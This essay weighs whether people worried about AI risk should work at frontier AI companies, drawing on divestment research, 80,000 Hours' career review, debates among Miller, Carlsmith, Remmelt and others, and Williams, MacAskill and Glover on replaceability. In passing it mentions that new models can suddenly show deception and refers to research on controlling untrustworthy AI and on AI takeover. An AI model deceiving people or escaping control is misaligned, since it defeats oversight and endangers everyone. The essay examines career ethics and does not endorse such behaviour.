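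This success depended on special conditions. Coal companies need a lot of capital and borrow it through banks they have known for years, and the banks that adopted exit policies had provided 60% of the industry's debt. Promises alone achieve less. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop-removal mining, a destructive way of reaching coal, and found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. However, banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans, which gives some support to Miller's view that public shame matters.

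*Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2021) suggests that pressure to divest at home may also shift investment to countries with laxer rules. The study found that, across 33 countries between 2000 and 2015, pledges to divest went together with less finance for domestic oil and gas companies. But Ascui, quoted in the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Research Shows Fossil Fuel Divestment Works* (2021), said that global oil and gas finance had still grown by over 8% a year since the movement began in 2008.

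Like coal companies, AI companies need enormous investment, in their case for chips and data centres. But Google can support DeepMind from the profits of its other products, and Green and Vallee expect exit policies to do little against firms that can finance themselves. A company that borrowed heavily from a handful of lenders would be more exposed to such policies. To work through financial pressure, Miller's campaign should probably target such lenders, and they would have to withdraw together.

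Even then, scarcer money might not make a company more careful. Cordt, Daubanes and Ma modelled US and Canadian oil projects and found that modest increases in the cost of capital raise production, because they make the industry more short-sighted. This result depends on how oil companies time their drilling, so it does not carry over directly to AI, but it suggests that financial pressure does not always slow a dangerous business down.

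### Does it keep people away?

The evidence on shares may underrate what stigma can do to recruitment, because a sold share gets a new owner but a gifted researcher who stays away takes her skills with her. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) is the closest test of Miller's claim about talent, and combines Swiss wage data with experiments. The researchers asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with what tens of thousands of employees earned. After they controlled for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties, a one standard deviation increase in perceived immorality was associated with 7–15% higher wages, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. Disreputable industries may have other drawbacks that explain the higher pay, so the researchers also built a small labour market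 in the laboratory.

In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, 240 participants competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. The job in some groups was to give a client honest advice, and in others to give dishonest advice that was likely to cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. The researchers had used a separate game beforehand to measure participants' willingness to lie for personal gain. When the job was dishonest, those less willing to lie sought work 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. The dishonest job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more than the honest one, which paid around 3 francs, and employers filled fewer than four positions a round on average, compared with about six for the honest job.

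That is what Miller would predict. But the simulated employers had a limit on what they could offer, and positions stayed empty when workers asked for more. AI companies have more room to raise their offers, and Miller himself complains that they pay people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year to ignore their doubts. If a company can match whatever extra pay people demand, stigma raises the cost of its research without slowing it much. And if AI systems take over more of the research, as 80,000 Hours now warns they may, the companies will need fewer people whom stigma might deter.

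A second experiment by Schneider and colleagues bears even more closely on safety jobs. The job now involved choosing a false statement about gun violence to show to other people and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun control. All the positions would be filled whatever the participants did, and anyone who took one could give up some pay to move less money, so someone who cared only about results had good reason to take the job and limit the damage. The scrupulous participants still tended to avoid it, apparently because they did not want to take part in such work.

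A stigma on every role at an AI company could work the same way. It would put off conscientious applicants first, including those a safety team most needs, and leave more of the jobs to people who mind least. Miller's argument leaves out this drawback. Unexpectedly, participants in the experiment who took the harmful job also reduced its harm more often than those in a comparable beneficial job increased its benefit. Schneider and colleagues are not certain why, but suspect that higher pay made people more willing to spend some of it on doing good.

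An AI career also differs from a laboratory job in which the dishonesty is obvious, because many AI engineers think their work is good for the world. Stigma affects them only if it comes from people whose opinion they value. A commenter named Matrice told Miller that AI developers mostly mix with other developers and technology enthusiasts, so a boycott of the companies' products would hurt more than ostracism. Miller thought boycotting the big technology companies was impractical and preferred pressure from people who know the developers personally.

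Outside the laboratory, the evidence on recruitment is mostly anecdotal. Schneider and colleagues mention press reports that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. They also note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have told investors that their image makes hiring difficult. Both tobacco companies stayed in business long after the public turned against smoking.

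### The slow route through the law

Tobacco is perhaps the most encouraging precedent for a stigma campaign, though it offers little evidence that such a campaign can deprive an industry of money. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, a University of Oxford report with funding from the environmental charity WWF-UK, examined earlier campaigns to predict what would happen to fossil fuels. Over three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely organisations had substantially divested from tobacco shares, while the big tobacco companies' cash flows boomed.

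The report judges stigma a far greater threat to a company than the loss of a few shareholders, mainly because stigma leads to laws. In almost every campaign that Ansar and colleagues reviewed, campaigners successfully lobbied for restrictive laws. Opponents of tobacco won taxes and legal settlements worth many billions of dollars, and the anti-apartheid campaign helped bring about a 1986 US law restricting loans and exports to South Africa. *Voice Through Divestment* similarly argues that a pledge to divest from fossil fuels matters mainly as a public statement of disapproval, which has much more effect than selling the shares.

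The record is less impressive on closer inspection. The report's tobacco examples begin with a US law of 1969, but by its own chronology health organisations started selling tobacco shares in the 1980s, so divestment cannot have caused that law. Evidence that smoking kills probably contributed much to both the stigma and the legislation. Opponents of AI have no comparable death toll to cite, and if the extinction they fear happened, it would be too late to legislate. Laws can also fail to achieve their aim. The campaign over atrocities in Darfur produced a US divestment act in 2007, but China and three Asian state oil companies kept Sudan's oil flowing.

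Miller turned to stigma because regulation seemed too slow, but these findings show that stigma has worked best as a way of getting regulation. He argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* that the two reinforce each other and that a worldwide agreement on AI is probably impossible without worldwide stigma. That may well be true, but it makes stigma a step towards regulation, and so no faster than regulation. It also means that the stigma would have to take hold in China as well as in the West. In a later discussion he wrote that shaming AI developers "could work very quickly", with no need to wait for laws or treaties, but the history of tobacco gives little reason to expect this.

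Ansar and colleagues offer some support for the premise that the message must be unqualified. Stigma rarely falls evenly on an industry. Some arms and tobacco companies escaped disapproval while a few others became scapegoats, often because they had failed to reinvent themselves. An AI company with a well-known safety team might escape in the same way, and every respected person who joined would make this easier. But the chance to escape disapproval by behaving better also gives a company a reason to do so, and campaigners would remove that reason by calling every company equally evil, as Miller wants.

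### Does condemnation close people's ears?

Miller defended his strategy again on LessWrong in 2025, this time against people who mostly shared his fears. He argued that mild language makes warnings about AI hard to believe. People would denounce anyone who threatened their own children and rally others against them, so those who describe a threat to all children but won't condemn the people behind it seem insincere. He thought many effective altruists held back because the AI developers were their friends, housemates and neighbours. He also wanted to let employees redeem themselves, after a period of intense shame, by blowing the whistle and joining the campaign.

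The commenter TsviBT accepted much of this but objected to calling people evil. In TsviBT's view, critics may tell an engineer that her work is evil, or that her company's goal is among the worst imaginable, because she can agree and stop. Calling her evil, TsviBT argued, escalates the conflict, cuts off communication and polarises both sides, which makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually.

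Miller answered the charge of polarising people with "Yes, I am". He wrote that AI developers and safety experts had been talking politely for a decade, while the technology pulled further ahead of the safety work. He thought opponents should polarise now, while they still had some moral and social leverage. His reply depends on the claim that influence from inside the companies has failed. Even if it has, an alternative could do worse, and Miller did not show that open hostility would do better.

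Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, joined the discussion and wrote that he was among the people the stigma was supposed to deter, and that he doubted it would work. Another commenter had implicitly compared people at AI companies to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Barak, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, found such comparisons abhorrent, and they did not make him want to talk to the people making them. One employee's reaction is weak evidence, and stigma can work on people who resent it. But Miller's plan for redemption depends on employees eventually siding with their accusers.

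A commenter named Knight argued that condemnation might backfire because calling someone evil forces onlookers to decide whether the accuser or the accused is the bad one. This can work when nearly everyone already agrees with the accuser, but a small group that tries it early may lose credibility, as Knight thought militant vegans had. Miller replied that most people were already worried about AI and only needed to learn that they were in the majority. Knight then cited a poll in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. Another commenter added that most people eat meat but hardly anyone builds AI, so condemning AI developers accuses few of the people whose support the campaign needs.

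These are good answers, but the poll is not enough to support Miller's argument, because someone can want governments to take extinction risk seriously without thinking that an interpretability researcher at Anthropic deserves to lose her friends. Knight also pointed out that campaigns against tobacco, fossil fuels and weapons targeted companies, chief executives and politicians and largely left researchers alone. The divestment studies likewise measure what disapproval does to firms, so the effect of making outcasts of individual scientists is largely untested.

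A backlash could also become partisan. In the discussion under *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, one participant thought that public anger could plausibly slow or stop AGI as long as it was bipartisan, and another agreed that the issue might instead split the parties. Miller has since taken his case to the American right, calling at a conference of national conservatives for a holy war against AI developers as traitors to their nation and faith. A LessWrong user named Kaj liked the idea of reaching conservatives but thought Miller had presented AI as a weapon of the left, which might lead liberals to support it. Miller answered that he was speaking to each audience in terms of its own values and would talk to liberals about inequality, but his speeches are public, so liberals can also hear what he tells conservatives.

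## How are the consequences of taking such a job weighed?

Miller wants people to shame the whole industry, whatever a particular job involves. The usual alternative is to estimate how much good and harm the job would do. The main guide to this is a career review by the charity 80,000 Hours. The charity explained on the EA Forum that it revised the review in 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about these jobs. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, repeated the review's short answer, "it's complicated", in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

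The charity lists considerations and gives no formula, but most of them fit into one:

N = B − s × (H / n) − E + C

N is the net amount by which the job lowers the risk of catastrophe. B is the amount of risk the employee's own work removes. H is the risk the whole company adds and n is its number of employees, so H / n is the average employee's share. The factor s adjusts that share to the role. It is 1 for an average job, higher for someone who trains larger models and lower for someone who protects models from theft. E is the risk the employee adds by making the company look more trustworthy, and C is the value of what she gains for her later work. A full calculation would also allow for what another candidate would have done in the job.

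The job does good if N is above zero. It is her best choice only if N is also higher than it would be for any other job she could get.

### An invented example

Suppose that a company with 1,000 employees raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 in a million. The average employee then adds 5 in a million. The company offers an engineer a safety role in which she would add a fifth of that, or 1 in a million, while her research would remove 3 in a million. If E and C are zero, the job lowers the risk by 2 in a million. A nonprofit has also offered her a job, in which she would remove 2.5 in a million and add nothing. On these numbers, the company job does good, but she should take the nonprofit job because it lowers the risk by more.

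The difference of 0.5 in a million would mean 4,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The example also shows why 80,000 Hours warns people away from ordinary jobs at these companies. A salesperson with an average share adds 5 in a million to the risk, enough to cancel the net benefit of more than two such safety researchers.

### The company's net effect

H is probably the hardest number to estimate, because it compares the real world with one where the company does not exist. If the company closed, its rivals could hire its researchers and buy its chips, so the risk would fall by less than its output suggests. But the company's progress may provoke rivals to race, or help them directly when its ideas leak. 80,000 Hours mentions both possibilities without saying which matters more.

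H could also be negative, meaning that the company lowers the risk. A careful company might set standards for others, or do safety research and watch for threats using early AI systems that are powerful but still safe. If the company in the example lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, an average employee would lower it by 5 in a million. The safety engineer would lower it by 4 in a million, 3 through her research and 1 by helping the company advance, so the salesperson would do more good than she would. This is why 80,000 Hours accepts that someone who strongly trusts a company's leadership might help it in almost any role. It is also a reason for caution, because changing one uncertain estimate by one percentage point turns the sales job from the worst of the three options into the best.

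80,000 Hours suggests judging a company by evidence that required some sacrifice from it, such as large expenditures, and treating what employees say with some suspicion, since they tend to believe in their company's decisions. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a lot of the reasoning he hears is based on a company having good vibes. He would rather ask whether its leaders kept their commitments and how they handled hard decisions.

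AI Lab Watch is a site that compares AI companies' safety practices. When 80,000 Hours revised its review, the site ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. The ranking helps someone choose between companies, but even the most careful company in a dangerous industry may add risk.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues, by contrast, that the companies' safety research does little to prevent AI from taking over, so the world would gain more from a safety-minded company closing than it would lose in research. Alternatively, the company could spend its whole budget on safety and international coordination until the money ran out. Anyone who accepts this argument should lower B and raise H, and both changes count against the job.

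### How bad is it to speed things up?

80,000 Hours calls the simple case against speeding up AI "very powerful", since faster progress leaves less time to make the technology safe. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI closer while nobody knows how to build it safely. But it does not treat the rule as decisive, partly because delay also has risks.

One consideration is the risk of a hardware overhang. If researchers slow down while factories keep making chips, anyone who speeds up later will have far more computing power, and progress may then jump suddenly. Safety researchers would have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend developing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours replies that Sam Altman's efforts to expand the chip supply undermine OpenAI's argument, because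 more chips make a later jump larger.

The argument also assumes that the supply of chips would keep growing if the companies slowed down. Remmelt (2024) doubts this in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, pointing out that the companies had been buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them. If their demand drives production, slowing them down would slow the chipmakers too, and the overhang would be smaller.

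80,000 Hours adds that a responsible company moving faster might keep more reckless ones out of the field. That argument is easy to abuse, because any company can consider itself the responsible one. Remmelt suspected that staff at all three leading companies were already making this argument about one another.

### Endorsement and career capital

An employee can add to the risk through her reputation alone if it makes regulators, customers or other applicants trust the company more than they should. The size of this effect depends on who she is. Hardly anyone will change their mind about OpenAI because an unknown graduate joined it, but a well-known critic of the industry who takes a job there sends a strong signal, whether or not she means to. She can reduce this effect by publishing her disagreements with the company, but only among people who read them.

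The charity 80,000 Hours uses "career capital" to mean what a job adds to someone's later usefulness, including skills, connections, credentials and character. It thinks that for many people a frontier AI company is among the best places to get it, because the strongest models and many of the people who will shape the technology are there. For junior people, career capital can be more valuable than the work itself, since they have less immediate influence and longer careers ahead. But a job can also reduce someone's later usefulness. An employee may come to think like her colleagues, and after she leaves, governments and independent evaluators may distrust her, particularly if she still owns shares in the company.

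The value of career capital also depends on how much time is left to use it. Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, still counts it as one of the main things to look for in a job, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that it matters somewhat less now that powerful AI seems closer. In another interview, which Qureshi (2026) summarises, he said that forecasters he trusted saw about a 10% chance of AI starting to automate AI research that year. He still thinks people should plan at least five to ten years ahead, because what matters is when they can do the most good, and there may be plenty to do after AGI arrives.

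Todd argued that even someone with a five-year horizon should spend a year on training that makes her 20% more productive. This is slightly too optimistic if she produces nothing during that year, because four years at 120% equal only 4.8 ordinary years. She would break even at the end of the sixth year, or of the third if the training made her 50% more productive. A job in which she does useful work while learning is better than a year of study, provided the work itself does no harm.

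Some people would accept doing a little harm to get the training such a job provides. 80,000 Hours based its review partly on surveys of people it considers experts, including one about whether people worried about AI should take capabilities jobs. An anonymous respondent pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase that number by only 1/6,000. The respondent thought that what this person learned would do much more for safety.

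That is less reassuring than it sounds, because one person's contribution to safety is also tiny. If the whole field's work added three percentage points of risk, 1/6,000 of that would be 5 in a million, the same as an average employee adds in the invented example. The respondent may still be right about the balance, but we can't tell from the fraction alone. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical behaviour, and it recommends trying hard to get the training elsewhere. But it thinks it's too dogmatic to say that nobody may ever do some harm as part of a plan to do more good.

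### The best alternative job

People often compare a company job with doing nothing, which makes the job look better than it is. 80,000 Hours says there are now many more places to work on AI risk outside the companies, including government institutes, think tanks, universities and nonprofit research groups. Some badly need staff. According to Qureshi, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has about 30 promising projects but only enough people for one or two each quarter. Government institutes can't match the companies' salaries, so a good engineer willing to accept less money may be especially valuable there.

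What she loses by staying outside depends on the project. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, noted that unwanted behaviour such as deception can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so someone who wants to catch and correct it early may need access to the newest ones. Researchers studying how models work internally still have plenty to discover in models that anyone can download. Todd agreed that it depends on the project. He said a safety technique does little good until somebody builds it into the product, which is easier from inside. But he added that Redwood Research, an independent group, had helped to pioneer methods for controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

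The comparison is different for someone who already has the job. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page that accompanies the charity's video about OpenAI, tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence which "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees got clarifications and commitments from the company by raising concerns about its political activities. Jade Leung, once its governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published an influential scenario of how AI might develop. In the last two cases, the benefit came only after people had left OpenAI and used what they had gained there in other work.

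### How the answer moves

Each row of the table changes one estimate in the invented example and keeps the others the same. The last two columns show how much each job lowers the risk, in parts per million. A minus sign means the job raises it.

| What changes | Company job | Outside job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.5 |
| Access to better models lets her remove 4 instead of 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The outside job removes only 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
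| The company lowers the risk by 0.5 points instead of raising it | 4 | 2.5 |
| Her good name adds 1.5 by making the company look safe | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The company adds 2 percentage points instead of 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Her research ends up speeding the company as much as an average job | −2 | 2.5 |

Each of these changes is plausible, and the uncertainty is probably much larger than they suggest. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the same unit, calling a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe a microdoom. It assumes that 100,000 safety workers would lower the risk by 20 percentage points and that each new person helps less than the one before. With 350 people already in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms. Todd estimated in 2026 that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full-time on the danger of losing control of AI, and with 2,000 the same model gives about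 9. The paper describes its models as extremely naive, and a more recent calculator, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, admits that one crucial input is made up.

Averages are also misleading. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* noted that 500 safety researchers probably have far more than half the chance of preventing disaster that 1,000 would have, so one extra researcher achieves less than the average. The same may be true of the company's 1,000 employees, in which case a new one adds less than 5 in a million unless she has a skill the company can't easily find.

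Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement about these jobs comes from how likely people think an existential catastrophe is. The formula suggests that this is only partly right. If everything in the example is twice as dangerous and every safety effort removes twice as much risk, the outside job still scores higher than the company job, 5 to 4. Whether safety research works matters more. Todd also described pessimists as people who think alignment research has almost no hope of succeeding, and that belief changes the answer because it pushes B towards zero without reducing the harm.

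Even with made-up numbers, the formula helps identify which disagreement matters. Some of its results also hold under most estimates. An ordinary sales job, for example, comes out as harmful unless the company itself makes the world safer, teaches the salesperson something very valuable or would have hired someone just as good. The result for a safety job depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. Todd therefore wants people spread across different strategies, with some campaigning for a pause and others preparing for a world without one. That makes sense for a whole movement, but each person still has to know which strategy needs more people.

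### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

An opponent of Anthropic could use Carlsmith's premises. He gives double-digit odds that AI destroys humanity's future, and he thinks nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He also writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in humanity's extinction or loss of power. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have AI systems weaker than superintelligence solve the problem in time, while companies and countries race each other. Working out its details for much of the previous year made him more pessimistic. He thinks only the prospect that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway could justify trying to build it.

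He nevertheless judges Anthropic good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He expects it to do useful things that few others can, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models, telling the public what it finds and supporting good regulation. He thinks this outweighs what Anthropic adds to the AI race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also gives reasons to doubt this test, which requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Many of them might be doing safety work elsewhere. He distrusts any argument that relies on the company acting well when this would seriously hurt its business.

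Carlsmith says his judgement of Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. By default, he writes, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is doing, but her own work can outweigh that. The invented example supports this, since the safety role lowers the risk by 2 in a million if the company is harmful and by 4 if it is beneficial. But if an outside job would lower the risk by 2.5 in a million, the safety role is the better choice only if the company is beneficial, so the judgement of the company can easily decide whether to take the job.

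The role is to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Carlsmith raises an obvious objection: the worst danger probably comes from AI systems that disobey such a document. Almost anyone could write a rule against taking over the world, but getting a system to follow it is difficult. He replies that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions had unforeseen consequences, that the document's content may affect how well a model learns to obey it, and that the document matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thinks his background suits the work unusually well. These are good reasons to think B is above zero, but they don't show how large it is.

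Carlsmith also worried that the job would stop him from speaking openly. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his work there, and he would consider losing this freedom a strong reason to leave. He admits that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety field's talent, which makes people less willing to criticise it, and that he is adding to the problem. He expects to learn a lot. A commenter, Tobias Häberli, pointed out that outsiders could benefit too if Carlsmith helped them work out how far to trust Anthropic.

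Greg Colbourn, another commenter, wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He copied out more than a dozen of Carlsmith's own statements, including ones about the missing plan and the distorting effect of shares, and said that the counterarguments were much weaker. Colbourn thought Carlsmith knew deep down that taking the job was unconscionable and was straining to justify it. The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger.

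Chappell is right that there is no contradiction. Many of the statements Colbourn quotes are about the danger of the technology or the conduct of the company, and someone can believe all of them and still think that a particular job reduces the danger. Others are about drawbacks of the job, such as limits on what Carlsmith can say in public and pressure on his judgement. These count against taking it, but there being many drawbacks doesn't mean they outweigh the benefits, and the list is long partly because Carlsmith was candid.

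Colbourn's next point is better. He complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company, for instance as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith discussed this in general terms. He supports such restraint, but thinks the world also needs progress on safety, partly because a pause is only useful if somebody uses the time, and he argues that people inside a company can sometimes promote restraint too. But he never compares the Anthropic job with the best thing he could do against the company. He says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and chooses not to explain his thinking in detail.

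That comparison could change the answer. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a gifted advocate would raise the chance of getting one by only 0.003 percentage points. Her work would lower the risk by 3 in a million, more than either of the engineer's two offers would. Nobody can measure such a small change in a treaty's chances, but the benefit of one more safety researcher is just as hard to measure. Leaving the treaty out because it is uncertain would favour the company job for no good reason.

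### Weighing that ends in condemnation

Calculating consequences doesn't have to lead to a lenient answer. Remmelt, who had complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, thinks that even a technical safety researcher at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic should expect to do harm. In his 2024 post, Remmelt gives four reasons:

- **Safety research can't keep up.** Other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world, and he thinks no general method can make such systems safe.
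- **It helps the companies build better products.** Techniques for inspecting and aligning a model also make it more useful, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for creating them.
- **The job can change.** Managers under competitive pressure may move safety staff to product work, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it harder to keep one's bearings.
- **It makes the company look safe.** This helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

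Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the first and third reasons make the job less valuable but can't make it harmful. The other two could in principle, but he doubted that their effects were big enough. If Remmelt was right, it would apparently be better for AI companies to spend less on safety, and Cotton-Barratt wanted very strong arguments before accepting such a surprising conclusion. He is right about each reason on its own, but their effects combine. If safety research achieves almost nothing, B is close to zero, so even a little acceleration or misplaced trust makes the job harmful. In the invented example, the engineer would do 1 in a million of harm, even without counting her effect on the company's image.

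Remmelt then gave more importance to AI companies' safety image, because the companies depend on investors, customers and regulators, who judge safety largely by appearances. He argued that a safety team improves a company's appearance much more than it improves the technology, so outsiders let the company expand when they might otherwise have stopped it. He thought that restricting what the systems are for and where people use them would make them safer, and that the researchers' work makes such restrictions less likely.

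Cotton-Barratt accepted that the conclusion would follow if the premise were true, but he doubted the premise. He thought imperfect methods might keep AI systems under control long enough for them to help with the harder problems, and that researchers who monitor what models can do might alarm the public instead of soothing it. He also didn't think investors or regulators could tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so a talented researcher who stayed away would barely change how safe the company looked. Remmelt called this last argument fair and said he would think about it. It weakens Remmelt's case against an individual researcher joining, but not his case against the companies having such teams for show.

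Derek Shiller, another commenter, thought even a largely ceremonial safety job might be worth having. Researchers who build more powerful models may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about it, and the company's politics may change. Remmelt expected competition to make those politics worse. Todd also gave a reason for doubt in 2026, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years. Someone waiting for the right moment may leave before it comes. But Todd also found the idea of no worried people at any of the top companies "pretty scary".

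Other critics of these jobs have examined the supposed benefits and found most of them small. An engineer good enough to get the job can probably do good research elsewhere without further training. If she discovers something important about alignment, a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from sharing it. She may also be unable to warn the public in an emergency, since the company might show its most sensitive results only to senior staff. She would probably get only one chance to speak out before the company cut off her access, and she could easily wait too long because the danger is likely to grow gradually.

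Shiller valued the chance to expose reckless behaviour, and Remmelt called this the crux for him. If some employees actually revealed their companies' wrongdoing, he could still imagine safety researchers there doing more good than harm. He advised employees to start with wrongs they could already document, such as copying protected works and underpaying data workers, because it would be too late once there were clear signs of extinction risk.

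## If someone else would take the job, does refusing it matter?

The calculations so far leave out the other applicants. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, the company will probably hire somebody else, and much of the good or harm will happen anyway. Scientists have used the same excuse for weapons research, and philosophers were debating it decades before anyone applied it to AI.

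### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

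A utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who judges results by people's happiness, will tell George to accept the job because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and that it is a mistake to find it obvious. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams calls negative responsibility. They leave no room for the ordinary idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may have built much of his life around opposing cruelty or these weapons. If he has to drop that commitment whenever another person's plans change which choice has the best results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this "an attack on his integrity".

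A utilitarian might try to accommodate George's reluctance by counting his distress as a bad consequence of taking the job. Williams rejects this because, if taking the job is right, a utilitarian should consider George's guilt irrational and give it little weight. More importantly, George regards his reluctance as a judgement that the work is wrong, not just as an unpleasant feeling.

The consequentialist can reply that the people the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does, and that he is putting his own integrity ahead of their safety. Williams takes this objection seriously. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers a traveller named Jim the chance to save nineteen by shooting one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it. So he doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences, and he asks how much it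 matters that Jim's captives are standing in front of him, while other possible victims are hypothetical, far away or not yet born.

An engineer considering an AI job is in some ways between Jim and George. Far more people are at risk than in Jim's case, but the danger is as remote as in George's. She also has more choices than George, because someone good enough for Anthropic can usually find other work, and Williams admits that his example arbitrarily restricts George's options. She may not share George's commitment either. If she cares most about preventing extinction, a safety job may express her convictions, while training larger models may betray them.

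### MacAskill's subtraction

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave the consequentialist side its most developed defence in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, she saves only one more life a week by taking the job. The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose an altruist becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. She probably causes no more carbon emissions than the person who would otherwise have had the job, and perhaps fewer. MacAskill argues that the people threatened by climate change would want her to take it, since nobody loses and some people gain from her donations.

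MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill concludes from this that working for an immoral organisation isn't always immoral.

MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but thinks most people choosing a career are not like George. Many have no deep commitment against the industry, and others have misunderstood their own commitment. A campaigner who hates oil companies because she cares about the climate should reconsider if she could do more for the climate by working at one. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

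This argument is a good reply to anyone who refuses an AI job only because the company disgusts them, but it supports fewer jobs than it first seems to. Schindler did his official work badly on purpose, whereas a machine-learning engineer at OpenAI normally tries to do hers well. MacAskill's case is also easiest to make when the recruit does no more harm than the person who would otherwise take the job. If she would do more harm, he requires the benefit to be much larger than the harm, and he doubts that it is right to cause 100 deaths, even as a side effect, to save 101 people. He doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing. Someone who puts building superintelligence in that category can accept most of his paper and still refuse the job.

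A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objected that MacAskill relies on replaceability to set aside the harm a job does. The post quotes a man who says he worked on Wall Street for over three decades. He thinks everyone who helped turn mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned to undo the damage. MacAskill can answer that the total damage doesn't tell us how much one trader added. But if every trader can say this, it is hard to see who caused the damage.

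### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so the excuse seems to justify almost anything. Yet Glover thought people who judge actions by their consequences would find it very hard to reject. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, summarises his position as saying that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Glover's answer to the excuse is that most actions do make a difference.

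Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who enter a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from each bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, although the villagers have lost their whole lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch. Dividing an AI company's risk among its employees follows the same principle, which rules out the excuse that one engineer's part is too small to matter. It doesn't rule out the excuse that someone else would take the job, because a bandit who stays home saves no beans if another is waiting to replace him.

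Glover therefore looks for side effects in the case of a scientist offered a job in weapons research. A scientist who cares about being useful can look for better work elsewhere, while whoever takes the job instead might not have chosen useful work anyway. Accepting the job would also make the field somewhat more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion. If he refused on principle, he would slightly improve the moral climate of science and could campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. The runner-up, if turned down, would probably complain about the shortage of jobs rather than campaign.

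The scientist might instead take the job and work as slowly as he could without getting fired. Glover doubts that this is safe. A person who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life, and constant self-disgust can destroy the self-respect that moral behaviour depends on. Schindler managed it, but these risks are a reason not to treat him as a model for an ordinary career.

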